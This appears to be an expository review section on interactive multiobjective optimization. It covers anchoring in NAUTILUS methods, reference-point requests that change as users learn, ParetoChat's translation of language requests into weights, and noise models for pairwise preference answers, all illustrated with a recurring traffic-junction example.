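The NAUTILUS methods go further by starting from a point that nobody would want. *NAUTILUS method* (Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues, 2010) bases the original version on the assumptions that past experience shapes people's hopes and that people react differently to gains and losses. *NAUTILUS Framework* (Miettinen and Ruiz, 2016) also cites Buchanan and Corner's result as a reason for this approach.

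The search usually starts at the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective found anywhere on the Pareto front. For the junction this is (1, 2). The decision maker chooses a number of steps and indicates which improvements they want. The software finds a solution on the front that fits these preferences and, with n steps left, moves 1/n of the remaining distance towards it. No step makes any objective worse, and only the last one reaches the front.

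This removes the effect of loss aversion in the junction example, because every policy offers only gains relative to (1, 2). B is worth 5.4, C 5.0 and A 4.8, so the decision maker who counts losses double now chooses B.

But the nadir point is still a reference point. Suppose someone has a weight of 0.52 on drivers, so that B is worth 6.56 to them and C 6.48, but they feel gains with diminishing sensitivity, in proportion to the square root of their size. From (1, 2), B offers gains of 7 and 3, and C offers 5 and 5. The weighted square roots add up to 2.21 for B and 2.24 for C, so the person chooses C even though B is worth more to them. A low start can thus favour balanced solutions over lopsided ones. Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues (2019) remark in *NAUTILUS Navigator* that a somewhat better solution is likely to satisfy people more if they have seen a very unsatisfactory one first. This effect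 may make the session more pleasant, but it also comes from the starting point.

The first direction also matters. Suppose the decision maker begins with the slogan "pedestrians first" and heads for D (4, 8) in five steps. The first three steps lead to (1.6, 3.2), (2.2, 4.4) and (2.8, 5.6). At the third step, B drops out of reach because its pedestrian score of 5 is below the current 5.6. If the decision maker realises only then that drivers matter more to them than they thought, C is the best policy they can still reach without going back.

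The NAUTILUS methods also let the decision maker go back, and they show the range of scores still reachable on each objective. In this example, the best available score for drivers would fall from 8 to 6 at the third step, which is a useful warning if the decision maker notices it. NAUTILUS Navigator updates these ranges continuously as they shrink and lets the user return to any earlier point. However, it also asks for aspiration levels at the start, and those can become anchors too.

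Ruiz and colleagues write that the user avoids anchoring around the starting solution, but they demonstrate the method on only one example, a power plant with three objectives, and do not compare different starting points. On this evidence, NAUTILUS removes one specific problem, an attractive early solution that the user is reluctant to give up. The first direction the user chooses probably takes on some of that solution's influence. The documentation of DESDEO, a software package for interactive optimization, also suggests using NAUTILUS to find an initial solution for another method, in which case that solution becomes the new anchor.

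### Choosing a remedy

Leaving out the starting solution is the easiest remedy, and it suits people who know the problem well enough to explore on their own. When a question needs a suggested value, also showing an opposite value can partly offset its effect. *The effects on anchoring of increasing quantities of disconfirming evidence* found that one or two pieces of evidence against an anchor reduced or eliminated its effect, while a third had no further effect. For weights, the best–worst tradeoff method takes 2N − 3 comparisons for N objectives instead of N − 1, which is one more for three objectives and eight more for ten. NAUTILUS best suits people who keep refusing tradeoffs and so never get far from the starting solution.

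All these remedies try to prevent anchoring. Starting from several widely separated solutions can also reveal it. Lahtinen and colleagues credit this approach to the 1990 washing-machine paper.

### Running two starts and reading a disagreement

The analyst should choose two starting points near opposite ends of the front, such as A and E, so that the likely favourites lie between them. Both runs should use the same method and the same limit on rounds, without default aspiration levels that could lead both runs to the same solution. If several people take part, half should begin with A and half with E. Otherwise, the effect of anything they learn during the first run will look like an effect of the starting point.

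The first run will always have some influence on the second. Sun and colleagues gave each participant only one set of suggestions because earlier ones might influence later answers. Taking a break between the runs helps, as does keeping the first result off the screen. It is also worth telling the decision maker that they don't have to reach the same solution twice.

If both runs end at B, the starting point probably made little difference, although the decision maker may have remembered B and looked for it again. If each run ends where it began, the decision maker has hardly searched. The analyst should then show them more of the front before drawing conclusions.

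Suppose the run from A ends at B and the run from E ends at C. Each result lies on the side of its own start, as anchoring predicts. But random error can also make two runs differ, and error alone would put the results in this order half the time, so one person's disagreement is weak evidence of anchoring. A group can provide much better evidence. If ten people each reach different results in their two runs, and nine of them differ in the direction anchoring predicts, chance alone would produce nine or more such cases only about 1% of the time.

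With a single decision maker, it is more useful to ask which of the two results they prefer. The analyst can show B and C side by side, with neither marked as the current solution, and describe both relative to a point halfway between them. Later in the session, the analyst can repeat the comparison with the positions swapped. If the decision maker chooses B both times, B is the better recommendation. If the answer changes, B and C are probably nearly tied, and the choice between them matters less.

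Averaging the two results cancels the bias only if both starts shift the answers equally, and in the midvalue experiment the high suggestion seems to have had a much larger effect than the low one. Until the direct comparison resolves the difference, the analyst should report only the range that covers both results, which for B and C is a weight on drivers between 1/3 and 3/4.

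## Aspirations that change as achievable tradeoffs come into view

Decision makers can be influenced during a session by learning what is achievable, as well as by the starting solution. They often begin by asking for a solution that does not exist, discover this, and ask for something else. Some methods rely on such revisions, letting the decision maker state aspiration levels and change them after every result. Someone reading the record may then mistake a new request for a new preference.

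### From a request to a policy

One popular method of this kind is the reference-point method, which Andrzej Wierzbicki developed around 1980. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes its steps. The decision maker names an aspiration level for each objective, and these levels form the reference point. The software finds an undominated solution near or beyond that point. The decision maker looks at the solution's scores and either accepts it or changes the levels. This repeats until they are satisfied or run out of rounds.

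Wierzbicki's achievement function determines which solution the software shows. For a policy with scores z and a reference point r, it is

smallest value of sᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ × (sum of all sᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)),

and the policy with the highest total wins. The difference zᵢ − rᵢ is the surplus over the aspiration level on objective i, and it is negative if the policy falls short. The factors s put the objectives on a common scale, and ρ is a small positive number.

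At the junction, both scores have similar ranges, so every s can be 1. Suppose the decision maker first asks for (9, 9), the best score found anywhere on each objective, and later for (9, 5).

| Policy | Surpluses over (9, 9) | Smallest | Surpluses over (9, 5) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 2) | 0, −7 | −7 | 0, −3 | −3 |
| B (8, 5) | −1, −4 | −4 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| C (6, 7) | −3, −2 | −3 | −3, 2 | −3 |
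| D (4, 8) | −5, −1 | −5 | −5, 3 | −5 |
| E (1, 9) | −8, 0 | −8 | −8, 4 | −8 |

The first request returns C and the second returns B. The ρ term only breaks ties. For example, B and a policy scoring (8, 4) both have a smallest surplus of −1 over (9, 5), although B dominates that policy. The ρ term favors B because its surpluses add up to −1, while the other policy's add up to −2.

Unlike a weighted sum, this function can reach the parts of the front that bend inwards. A request for (9, 9) would still return C even if C scored only (6, 6). The function also handles modest requests, so someone who asks for (5, 6) gets C, which exceeds both levels by one point. Chen, Miettinen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods* that the function yields undominated solutions whether or not the reference point is achievable.

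The version in the DESDEO software can return several solutions per request because it also shifts each aspiration level in turn. If it raised each level by 4 points, the request for (9, 9) would return B and D as well as C, so the decision maker could see the solutions on either side of C.

### What a revised request implies about preferences

The decision maker with a weight of 0.6 on drivers would prefer (9, 9) to every policy, but so would someone with any other weight. We therefore can't learn anything about their tradeoffs from this first request. They may not even have chosen it, because DESDEO's version starts from the ideal point, which is (9, 9) at the junction.

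The software shows C, worth 6.4 to this person. They now know they cannot have both, so they keep the 9 for drivers and lower the level for pedestrians to 5. A policy scoring (9, 5) would be worth 7.4 to them, and the software returns B, which is worth 6.8. Their weight stayed at 0.6, and only their knowledge of the options changed.

The second request carries some information, though less than it seems to. Preferring (9, 5) to C means that 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), so w is above 2/5. Someone with a weight of 0.45 could make the same request, because they would value (9, 5) at 6.8 and C at 6.55. But they would value B at only 6.35, so after seeing it they would go back to C. Software that had recorded the request as "B over C" would be wrong about their preference, even though they had made no mistake. To tell these two people apart, the software has to show them B and C and let them choose.

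*Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) describes interactive methods as aiming more to guide the search than to learn the precise structure of someone's preferences, and adds that they should cope with inconsistent statements. The plain reference-point method copes with them by replacing each request with the next.

Other methods carry information over from round to round. In the treatment-planning method of Chen and colleagues, the decision maker adjusts one bound per round, either a soft bound (a level they would like) or a hard bound (a limit they insist on). The software treats these bounds as noisy readings of fixed hidden levels. This works well for slips, but less well when someone lowers a level after learning that it is out of reach. Combining the old 9 for pedestrians with the new 5 can give an estimate in between,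 which the person never asked for.

Users can also make requests without giving numbers. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), the user only names an objective to improve or relax. The software then sets lower bounds that guarantee an improvement on the chosen objective and looks for an undominated solution above them. Someone looking at C would just say "drivers". This request contains no level that could be misread, but it also doesn't show how much they would give up.

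### Exploring first and deciding later

Dividing a session into a learning phase and a decision phase helps to interpret such requests. A jump from one end of the front to the other is normal while people are still learning, but surprising once they are refining a choice.

Belton and colleagues distinguish the person's learning from the model's, and the two depend on different kinds of input. A request made out of curiosity may teach the person a lot about the problem, for example that (9, 9) is unavailable, but teach the model almost nothing about the person. The model learns more from a considered choice between B and C.

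The phases are not sharply separated. Someone may settle on a region, see an unexpectedly steep tradeoff there, and start exploring again. Belton and colleagues also discuss how to study learning in experiments with either human or virtual decision makers, two approaches that have produced very different kinds of evidence.

### How people's aspirations move

Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, had 164 students in Málaga balance social, economic and environmental objectives. Each student used one method: 56 used the reference-point method, 64 used E-NAUTILUS, and 44 used NIMBUS, in which the user marks which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

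Many students had misjudged what was possible. Of the 164, 99 said that some solution had surprised them, often because the economic and environmental objectives conflicted so strongly. When students later compared their final solution with the one they had first imagined, only 7 of the 56 reference-point users described the two as similar, against 17 of 44 for NIMBUS and 26 of 64 for E-NAUTILUS. These counts come from written explanations. On a five-point similarity scale, the three groups gave almost identical averages, between 3.15 and 3.27, so the counts do not show that the reference-point method makes people revise more.

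After the first and fourth rounds, the students also wrote down their aims. Some wanted to improve a favourite objective and others wanted a balance, and overall these aims did not change between the two rounds. The later requests were mostly fine-tuning. This is consistent with people adjusting their levels while their underlying preferences stay the same, but the evidence is weak. "A balance" is compatible with a wide range of weights, and 36% of the reference-point users did not reach the fourth round. Afsar and colleagues also left the analysis of the solutions people found to future work, so their results do not show how far each person's levels moved.

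Restarts are a cruder sign that users revised their aspirations. About 43% of NIMBUS users started over at least once, compared with 18% of users of the reference-point method and 9% of E-NAUTILUS users. Some may have restarted to explore, but Afsar and colleagues suspect that NIMBUS users had trouble understanding which combinations of changes the method allows.

Economists have tracked aspiration levels more directly. In *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch had people run a simulated monopoly and try to maximize long-term profit. Participants had only qualitative knowledge of the market, which responded with delays. In a fifty-period version, they could use a planning tool to check whether a given aspiration level was feasible. Their levels changed largely as aspiration adaptation theory predicts. Roughly,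 the theory says that people raise targets they can reach and lower those they cannot. In many cases the levels ended up nearly constant.

This task has an advantage over the student experiment because its instructions fixed the ultimate goal. Participants were told to maximize profit throughout, and they still revised their intermediate targets. The more successful participants switched less often between the variables they set targets for. Persistence may not have caused their success, since people who understood the market better may have had less reason to switch.

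### Simulations that assume the movement

Researchers often compare methods using artificial decision makers, partly because a person who has used one method applies what they learned to the next. These simulations need a rule for moving the reference point, and that rule is an assumption about how people behave.

In the simulation by Chen, Miettinen and colleagues, the learning phase finds the largest gap between neighbouring solutions and aims the next reference point at it. Suppose the solutions so far are A, C and E. The gap between A and C is larger than the one between C and E, so the next reference point is aimed there and may well lead to B. A person who moved from (9, 9) to (9, 5) would get the same result, but the simulation's move doesn't reflect a preference for drivers. A utility function, with or without noise, determines which solutions the simulation favours only in the decision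 phase.

Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *An Artificial Decision Maker*, likewise send the reference point to the least explored area first. Their demonstration switches to the decision phase after four rounds and refines for three more. It refines the region where the algorithms have found the most solutions, so the simulated person doesn't need to prefer any of them. They leave out anchoring and other biases. Such a simulation can test whether an algorithm follows a changing reference point, but it provides no evidence about when real people stop exploring.

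Ceyhan used a language model as the decision maker and instructed it to explore first, then concentrate on promising regions. The model could learn the value of each solution it saw, but the function that determined those values never changed. On one set of three-objective problems, it found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told it to continue for at least 15 rounds, that rose to 9. Stopping early can therefore lead even someone with stable preferences to miss the best solution.

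### Requests in ordinary language

People using ParetoChat, the system Ceyhan tested, don't have to enter aspiration levels or weights. A language model converts their request into an optimization problem and passes it to a solver. "Balance both objectives" can become a weighted sum with equal weights, and a target value can become a reference point. If one objective has absolute priority, the system can use lexicographic optimization, which optimizes that objective first and uses the others only to break ties. The system shows the solution and explains how it interpreted the request.

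It also lets people save earlier solutions, return to them or use them as reference points. In one session on assigning food orders to couriers, the user first asked for a balanced solution and then explored two extremes. Minimizing delivery delay gave 144 minutes of delay and 381 minutes of travel to pickups. Minimizing pickup travel gave 368 minutes of delay and 286 of travel. The user then asked for something between the two and got 177 minutes of delay and 329 of travel. Later requests also referred back to these results. Returning to an earlier solution is a normal step in such a session, and the system does not have to treat it as an error.

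However, the translation can go wrong. In a second courier session, the user asked for a solution that minimized delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8 and each of the other two objectives 0.1, and got a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked it to reduce the delay further and to find the minimum, but ParetoChat used the same weights and returned the same solution. When the user repeated the request, ParetoChat raised the weight on delay to 0.9 and got 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user explicitly asked for the lexicographic method.

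After the user corrected the interpretation and restated the request, the delay fell no further, staying at 285 minutes. Total pickup delay rose from 4 minutes to 10 and nothing else improved, so the new solution was worse than the previous one. The courier solver does not guarantee optimal solutions.

The user kept asking for the same thing while the priority given to delivery delay rose from a weight of 0.8 to 0.9 and then to absolute priority. Anyone who reconstructed the user's preferences from the weights would wrongly conclude that delivery delay had become more important to them. The user wasn't committed to that request either, since they went on to minimize pickup delay and then asked for a balanced solution. A log needs to include the person's own words next to the parameters, or it may record a preference change that came only from how the requests were translated into weights.

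A misreading can also distort what people learn about the problem. In Ceyhan's introductory example, the user asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat said it had searched for a time as close as possible to that target and showed a 34-minute solution costing 25,000 euros. But the list of options included one that took exactly 30 minutes and cost 100,000 euros. Ceyhan explains that the system avoided this extreme because the user had earlier asked for balance. The user may have wrongly concluded that a 30-minute delivery time was impossible.

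### Changing course while policies are still training

In reinforcement learning, the achievable tradeoffs improve as the session proceeds, so a policy that looks poor for pedestrians may just need more training. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, found little earlier work on letting people steer this process. One approach, by Vamplew and colleagues, lets the user set a target point and change it before or during training. The software steers the average rewards towards the current target. The method can fail to converge when the user strongly favours one objective, and it needs a lot of memory.

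In Zeng's own method, the user picks a favourite from the undominated policies after each generation of training. The software sets a lower bound slightly below each of that policy's scores, at z − δ√|z| for a score of z, and continues training only policies that meet all the bounds. If the user picks C and δ is 0.2, the bounds are about 5.5 for drivers and 6.5 for pedestrians. B scores only 5 for pedestrians, so it gets no further training. The user can still return to B, because the software stores older undominated policies and allows choices outside the current bounds, but B will not have improved in the meantime.

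The method therefore treats every pick as a partial commitment, which can help or hurt. Zeng tested it with simulated users whose preferences were fixed. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, trading time against fuel, the interactive method reached the target that favoured speed in all five runs, after an average of 2.9 million training steps. Without user input, the algorithm never reached it within 5 million steps. With a simulated running robot, the interactive method failed to reach the target that favoured speed in four of five runs, while the algorithm without user input failed in only one.

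Zeng's explanation is that the bounds can trap the search around a policy that has stopped improving, while the simulated user keeps choosing it. A person might notice the lack of progress and try something else. Zeng also waits until after a warm-up period to ask for choices, because the first policies behave too erratically for a choice between them to mean much.

### When to ask for a commitment

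Before treating any answer as binding, the analyst should make sure the decision maker has seen the best achievable score on each objective and how much the other objectives must give up to reach it. At the junction, that means showing policies A and E. Because sessions tend to be short, the analyst should show these policies at the start rather than wait for someone to ask.

Until then, the software should treat aspiration levels, requests for extremes and questions such as "how low can it go?" as exploration. It should answer and store them, but not use them to exclude policies or update the utility function. If a number sounds firm, the analyst can ask what it means. When the decision maker lowers the level for pedestrians to 5, they may mean that they would like 5 or that they will accept nothing below it, and only the second meaning rules out A.

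A person has probably explored enough when successive requests keep leading to the same few policies and the results no longer surprise them. The analyst can check by asking them to predict a result. If someone at C wants two more points for drivers and expects pedestrians to lose about two, they understand the tradeoff there. If they expect pedestrians to lose nothing, another round of exploration is more useful than another answer about their preferences.

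The decision maker should commit by choosing between policies that exist. "If the city had to install B or C tomorrow, which would you pick?" is a better question than "What scores do you want?", because the answer cannot depend on an impossible option. They should know that this answer will count but still be able to take it back.

Waiting to narrow the search slows policy training, because the computer cannot improve every policy at once. A reasonable compromise is to narrow the search only after the person has picked from the same region in two successive rounds, and to keep training a few policies outside it. If the person's preferred policy stops improving, the software should widen the bounds, as Zeng suggests, and the analyst should ask the person again.

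## Choosing a model of error for pairwise answers

Even a decision maker who chooses between B and C in earnest can make mistakes. The software allows for them with a response model, a formula that gives the probability of each possible answer for a given utility function. The software also uses this formula to find which utility functions make the recorded answers likely. If the model allows for too few errors, one mistake can lead the software to the wrong utility function. If it allows for too many, it gives correct answers too little weight, and the decision maker has to answer more questions.

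### Constant errors and errors that depend on the gap

The simplest model assumes that people answer every question wrongly with the same probability τ. The repeated survey questions implied a τ of about 13%. At that rate, the decision maker with a weight of 0.6 on drivers chooses B over C and B over E with the same probability, 0.87. This is hard to believe, because B is better than C by 0.4 but better than E by 2.6, and people contradict themselves more often on near ties. A constant rate suits slips such as clicking the wrong button, which have little to do with the policies being compared.

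The probit model makes errors depend on the gap. The decision maker perceives each policy's utility with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and picks the policy that seems better. The difference between two independent errors of this kind has standard deviation √2 × σ. B therefore wins with probability

P(B over C) = Φ(0.4 / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is 1, this is Φ(0.28), or 0.61.

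The logistic model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, replaces the normal errors with errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

P(B over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 / s)).

Here s is the noise scale. With s = 1, the probability is 0.60.

| Pair | Utility gap | Constant error of 13% | Logistic, s = 1 | Probit, σ = 1 |
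|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B over A | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| B over D | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| B over E | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The choice between logistic and probit hardly matters for these numbers, because a probit with σ of about 1.2 would match the logistic column to within 0.01.

The choice of model matters more for large gaps when the noise is low. Suppose the decision maker chooses wrongly between B and C 13% of the time, which requires s = 0.21 or σ = 0.25. The logistic model then puts the chance of wrongly choosing E over B at less than 1 in 200,000, and the probit model puts it at roughly 1 in 10 trillion. But people do click the wrong button, and software that treats such an error as practically impossible will change its estimate of the weight drastically to explain the click. The remedy is to combine the models. If the software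 assumes that the decision maker answers at random on 2% of questions and follows the logistic model on the rest, even the most lopsided question has an error rate of at least 1%.

### Why utility and noise share one scale

Doubling every utility and doubling the noise leaves all these probabilities unchanged, because 0.8 / 2 equals 0.4 / 1. Choices can therefore identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise. Someone who cares little about the junction but answers carefully can give the same pattern of answers as someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly. To get definite numbers, the analyst has to fix one of the scales by convention, which is called normalization.

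For a linear utility, tradeoff weights that sum to 1 already keep utility on the same scale as the scores, so the only scale left to estimate is that of the noise, s. The analyst can instead set s to 1 and let the weights take any size, as standard logistic regression does. The inputs are then the differences between the two options in each pair, one for drivers' scores and one for pedestrians' scores. If the coefficients come out as 2.85 and 1.90, dividing each by their sum, 4.75, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing 1 by the sum gives s = 0.21.

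This calculation can fail badly in short sessions. In the earlier session with one mistake, the decision maker answered "B over A", "C over B" and "C over D". Any weight between 1/3 and 1/2 fits all three answers, so the regression can always improve the fit by making the coefficients larger. Its best estimate of the noise is zero, although one of the three answers was wrong.

### Estimating the noise from repeated questions

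Repeated questions give a more direct estimate. As long as the errors are independent, the calculation that turned 77% agreement into a 13% error rate works for any agreement rate a:

error rate = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With unit logistic noise, the decision maker would agree with themselves on B and C only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The estimate is imprecise for one person. Even 40 repeated pairs with 77% agreement are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%, and few decision makers would answer that many. It is better to start from an error rate measured on other people doing a similar task, and to use a few repeats to spot someone who is unusually unreliable. The repeats should include both close and lopsided pairs, since an average over all pairs does not show how errors depend on the gap between the options. With only five policies, people may also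 repeat an answer they remember, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

Repeats have another advantage over the regression, which counts every answer that doesn't fit a linear utility as noise. If the repeats agree but the regression finds a lot of noise, the utility formula is probably wrong.

### Probit errors without a fixed utility formula

In an early multi-objective method, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over utility functions, and combined it with probit answers. The Gaussian process gives every policy an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty, and policies with similar scores get similar estimates. It can therefore represent someone who judges a policy by the lower of its two scores, which no set of weights can do.

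The method still assumes that higher scores are better. It starts with equal weights and adds comparisons that the user never sees, in which each policy beats the worst possible scores and loses to the best possible ones. Both additions helped at first, but the equal weights later became a hindrance, so Zintgraf and colleagues removed them after five queries.

They then compared four types of query. In pairwise queries, the user compares a new policy with the winner of the last comparison. In ranking, the user inserts each new policy into a growing list. In clustering, the user picks one favourite and sorts the rest into groups. In the fourth type, the user ranks only the top few policies.

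In simulations with five objectives, pairwise queries led to worse policies than every other query type, especially when the noise was high. At the high noise level (σ = 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1), a user correctly judges a gap of 0.1 about 76% of the time. Full ranking generally did best, though at high noise its lead over clustering and top ranking was not significant. One reason may be that the simulation drew new errors for the whole list in every round, so a later ranking could correct an earlier mistake, while a policy that lost a pairwise comparison by mistake might not come up again.

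The advantage did not appear with people. Fifty online participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation, with one minute for each of three query types. They answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries, and reached similar utility with all three. They were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study did not measure how well people report their own. Ranking was still the most popular type among participants, as it was with both Amsterdam traffic experts.

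Users could rearrange the list, so they sometimes reversed an earlier answer. Zintgraf and colleagues kept both answers. They report that deleting the contradictory pairs made no significant difference, but they do not show the results. The probit formula may explain why. With unit noise, the probability of answering "B over C" and then "C over B" is 0.25 if the policies are equally good, 0.24 if the gap between them is 0.4 and 0.03 if it is 2.6. A contradictory pair is therefore weak evidence that two policies are close. If most reversals involve near ties, deleting them loses little information. The finding is less reassuring about reversals caused by a misunderstanding or a change of mind.

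### Allowing the answer "no difference"

So far, the decision maker has had to pick a winner even when B and C seem equally good. A third answer avoids this. In the threshold version of the probit model, the decision maker names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold γ. The probabilities for B and C become

P(B) = Φ((0.4 − γ) / (√2 × σ)) and P(C) = Φ((−0.4 − γ) / (√2 × σ)),

and the remaining probability goes to "no difference". With σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the decision maker chooses B with probability 0.47, C with 0.26 and "no difference" with 0.27.

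An answer of "no difference" is informative because it rules out strong preferences in both directions, while a choice of B or C rules them out in only one. B's lead over C is 4w − 2, so without noise, "no difference" would put w between 0.375 and 0.625.

The Bradley–Terry model has similar extensions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold version by Rao and Kupper (1967) and an alternative by Davidson (1970). Davidson's model gives B, C and "no difference" shares proportional to exp(0.2), exp(−0.2) and a constant ν. This keeps the odds of B against C the same as without the third answer, so 60% of the people who name a winner choose B. Under the probit threshold above, that share rises from 61% to 64%, because some of the doubtful choices become "no difference" answers. An analyst with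 enough data could test which pattern people follow.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, code "no preference" as 0.5, halfway between the two choices, and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This pulls the two utilities towards equality, although the person may only have meant that the difference was too small to notice. They also use 0.5 when the person finds the comparison ambiguous.

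A threshold learned from the answers can improve the result considerably, at least in simulations. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) studies products that are expensive to make and spoil quickly, so that a person can compare each new sample only with the previous one. The simulated evaluator answered "no difference" on 10% to 34% of random pairs, depending on the test problem. After 30 rounds, the method with a learned threshold lost the least utility on average on all seven problems. On one of them, it ordered 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 82% with the threshold fixed at zero. However, these tests favour the method because the simulated evaluator followed the same threshold formula. When the evaluator never answered "no difference", a rival method did better.

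Three operators of a machine that makes plant-based meat also tried the method. Each answered "no difference" two to four times during the session. All three were satisfied with the final product, and none made anything they preferred in up to four further attempts. The trial didn't compare the method with another, so it shows mainly that the method is workable.

Erarslan and colleagues learn the threshold but fix both the noise level σ and the typical size of differences in utility. Fixing one would be enough for normalization, so fixing both also assumes how noisy the person is. In their simulations, varying σ from a quarter of its default to four times its default made little difference to the optimization. A rough guess at σ may therefore be enough to find a good solution, but a claim such as "we are 95% sure that w exceeds 1/2" depends much more on σ.

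### Options that are hard to compare

In the models so far, a large utility gap makes a comparison easy. But a decision maker may find policies A and E hard to compare, even though A's utility is 2.0 higher, because the policies differ by 8 points for drivers and 7 for pedestrians, in opposite directions.

One way to represent this is to let the weight vary from answer to answer, for example with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A's lead over E is 15w − 7, so its standard deviation is 1.5, and the decision maker wrongly chooses E about 9% of the time. With separate errors of σ = 0.25 on each policy, that mistake would happen about once in 100 million answers. A varying weight makes errors more likely when the objectives conflict strongly, but never leads anyone to choose a dominated policy. This pattern fits the kidney study, where people were less consistent when the features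 were evenly split.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably both when options are nearly identical and when they are so different that they lose common ground for comparison. They assume that each person has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. If the squared distances of two options from that point are x and y, the person chooses the first with probability

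F((y − x) / (σ₀ × √(x² + y²))),

where F is a smooth curve such as the logistic and σ₀ sets the noise. The error on each option grows with its distance from the ideal.

For example, suppose someone's ideal setting for a machine is 50. Settings of 49 and 52 have squared distances of 1 and 4 from the ideal. With σ₀ = 1 and a logistic curve, the person correctly prefers 49 with probability 0.67. Settings of 40 and 61 have squared distances of 100 and 121, which differ by more, but the probability of a correct answer falls to 0.53. For 50 and 71, which are as far apart as 40 and 61, it is 0.73. The formula therefore lowers the probability of a correct answer when both options are far from the ideal, which is not quite the same as when they are far from each other.

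Nadagouda and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, text summaries and a simulated robot. These experiments compare ways of choosing queries, but they do not test whether people's reliability falls with distance as the formula assumes.

Another way to handle hard comparisons is to let people decline them. Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" as a fourth answer, separate from "no difference". In their model, the probability of "incomparable" rises with the spread between the gains and losses on the objectives. B and C conflict only mildly, so "incomparable" can be unlikely for that pair even if it is the most likely answer for A and E.

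They cite psychological experiments in which people postponed a choice more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study in which people who could postpone chose more consistently than people who had to choose. This is a good reason to let people postpone. But the extra answer gives limited information about preferences. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objective utilities can produce the same answer probabilities. Their work is theoretical, with a small simulated example.

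### Fatigue, order effects and correlated errors

None of these models accounts for fatigue, because their noise parameters stay fixed throughout the session. If a tired person's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, a model that uses the average will give the late answers too much weight and the early ones too little. The analyst could let s grow with the number of questions, but people often answer more reliably once they understand the problem, so s may need to shrink instead. Asking a few of the same pairs both early and late in the session would show which effect is stronger.

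Order effects require an extra term in the model. Suppose the decision maker gives whichever policy is on the left a bonus of 0.5. With unit logistic noise, they choose B over C with probability 0.71 when B is on the left and 0.48 when it is on the right. If B is always on the left, the software cannot distinguish this bonus from a real preference for B. If the software randomizes the sides, a constant term in the logistic regression estimates the bonus.

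Erarslan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out order and carry-over effects. Their procedure is particularly vulnerable to these effects because the person always compares a new sample with the one just before it. If people tended to prefer whichever sample came last, that would look like a preference for the later settings.

The models also treat errors in different answers as independent. Suppose the decision maker misreads B's score for pedestrians as 3. B then seems worth 6.0, so it loses to both A and C. With a constant error rate of 13%, two independent mistakes have a probability of only 1.7%, so the software would treat the two answers as strong evidence against B. Asking again doesn't help if the decision maker misreads the score again. Showing the scores in a different format or asking why they rejected B is better.

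Rankings raise a similar problem. When Zintgraf and colleagues convert a ranked list into pairs, each policy in the middle of the list appears in two pairs. An error about that policy affects both, but the probit formula treats them as separate evidence.

The logistic model with a small rate of random answers is a sensible starting point for an ordinary session, along with a "no difference" button and a random choice of which option appears on which side. A "can't compare" button is worth adding when the policies differ widely on several objectives. More elaborate noise models have more parameters, and a dozen answers are too few to estimate them.

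### What recent reinforcement learning methods assume

Recent methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning from preferences usually assume a stable, consistent preference, with at most independent random errors. Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons can recover the whole Pareto front if the person's preferences are transitive and constant over time. They also assume that the person can compare any two stretches of behaviour under any given weights. The person would have to answer questions such as "which is better if drivers count for 0.6?", which may be harder than saying which stretch they prefer. In their experiments, a program answers these questions using the true rewards.

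*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) allows for logistic errors but assumes that one hidden set of weights governs all the answers. Under that assumption, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of objectives and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee does not cover anchoring or a change of mind.

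Some experiments do include imperfect answers. *PB²* (2025) emphasizes results in which the simulated evaluator has a similarity threshold, on the grounds that people are less consistent when two behaviours look alike. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on the answers of several teachers with conflicting goals and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each teacher's answers. The simulated teachers normally make no errors, but in one test with a simulated running robot, the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers at random, and the method still performed reasonably well.

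That rate is close to the 13% implied by the survey experiments, but the reversals were independent of how close the options were and of earlier errors. The method also asks each teacher 3,900 questions by default, enough for many random errors to cancel out, whereas a person choosing a plan for the junction might answer a dozen.

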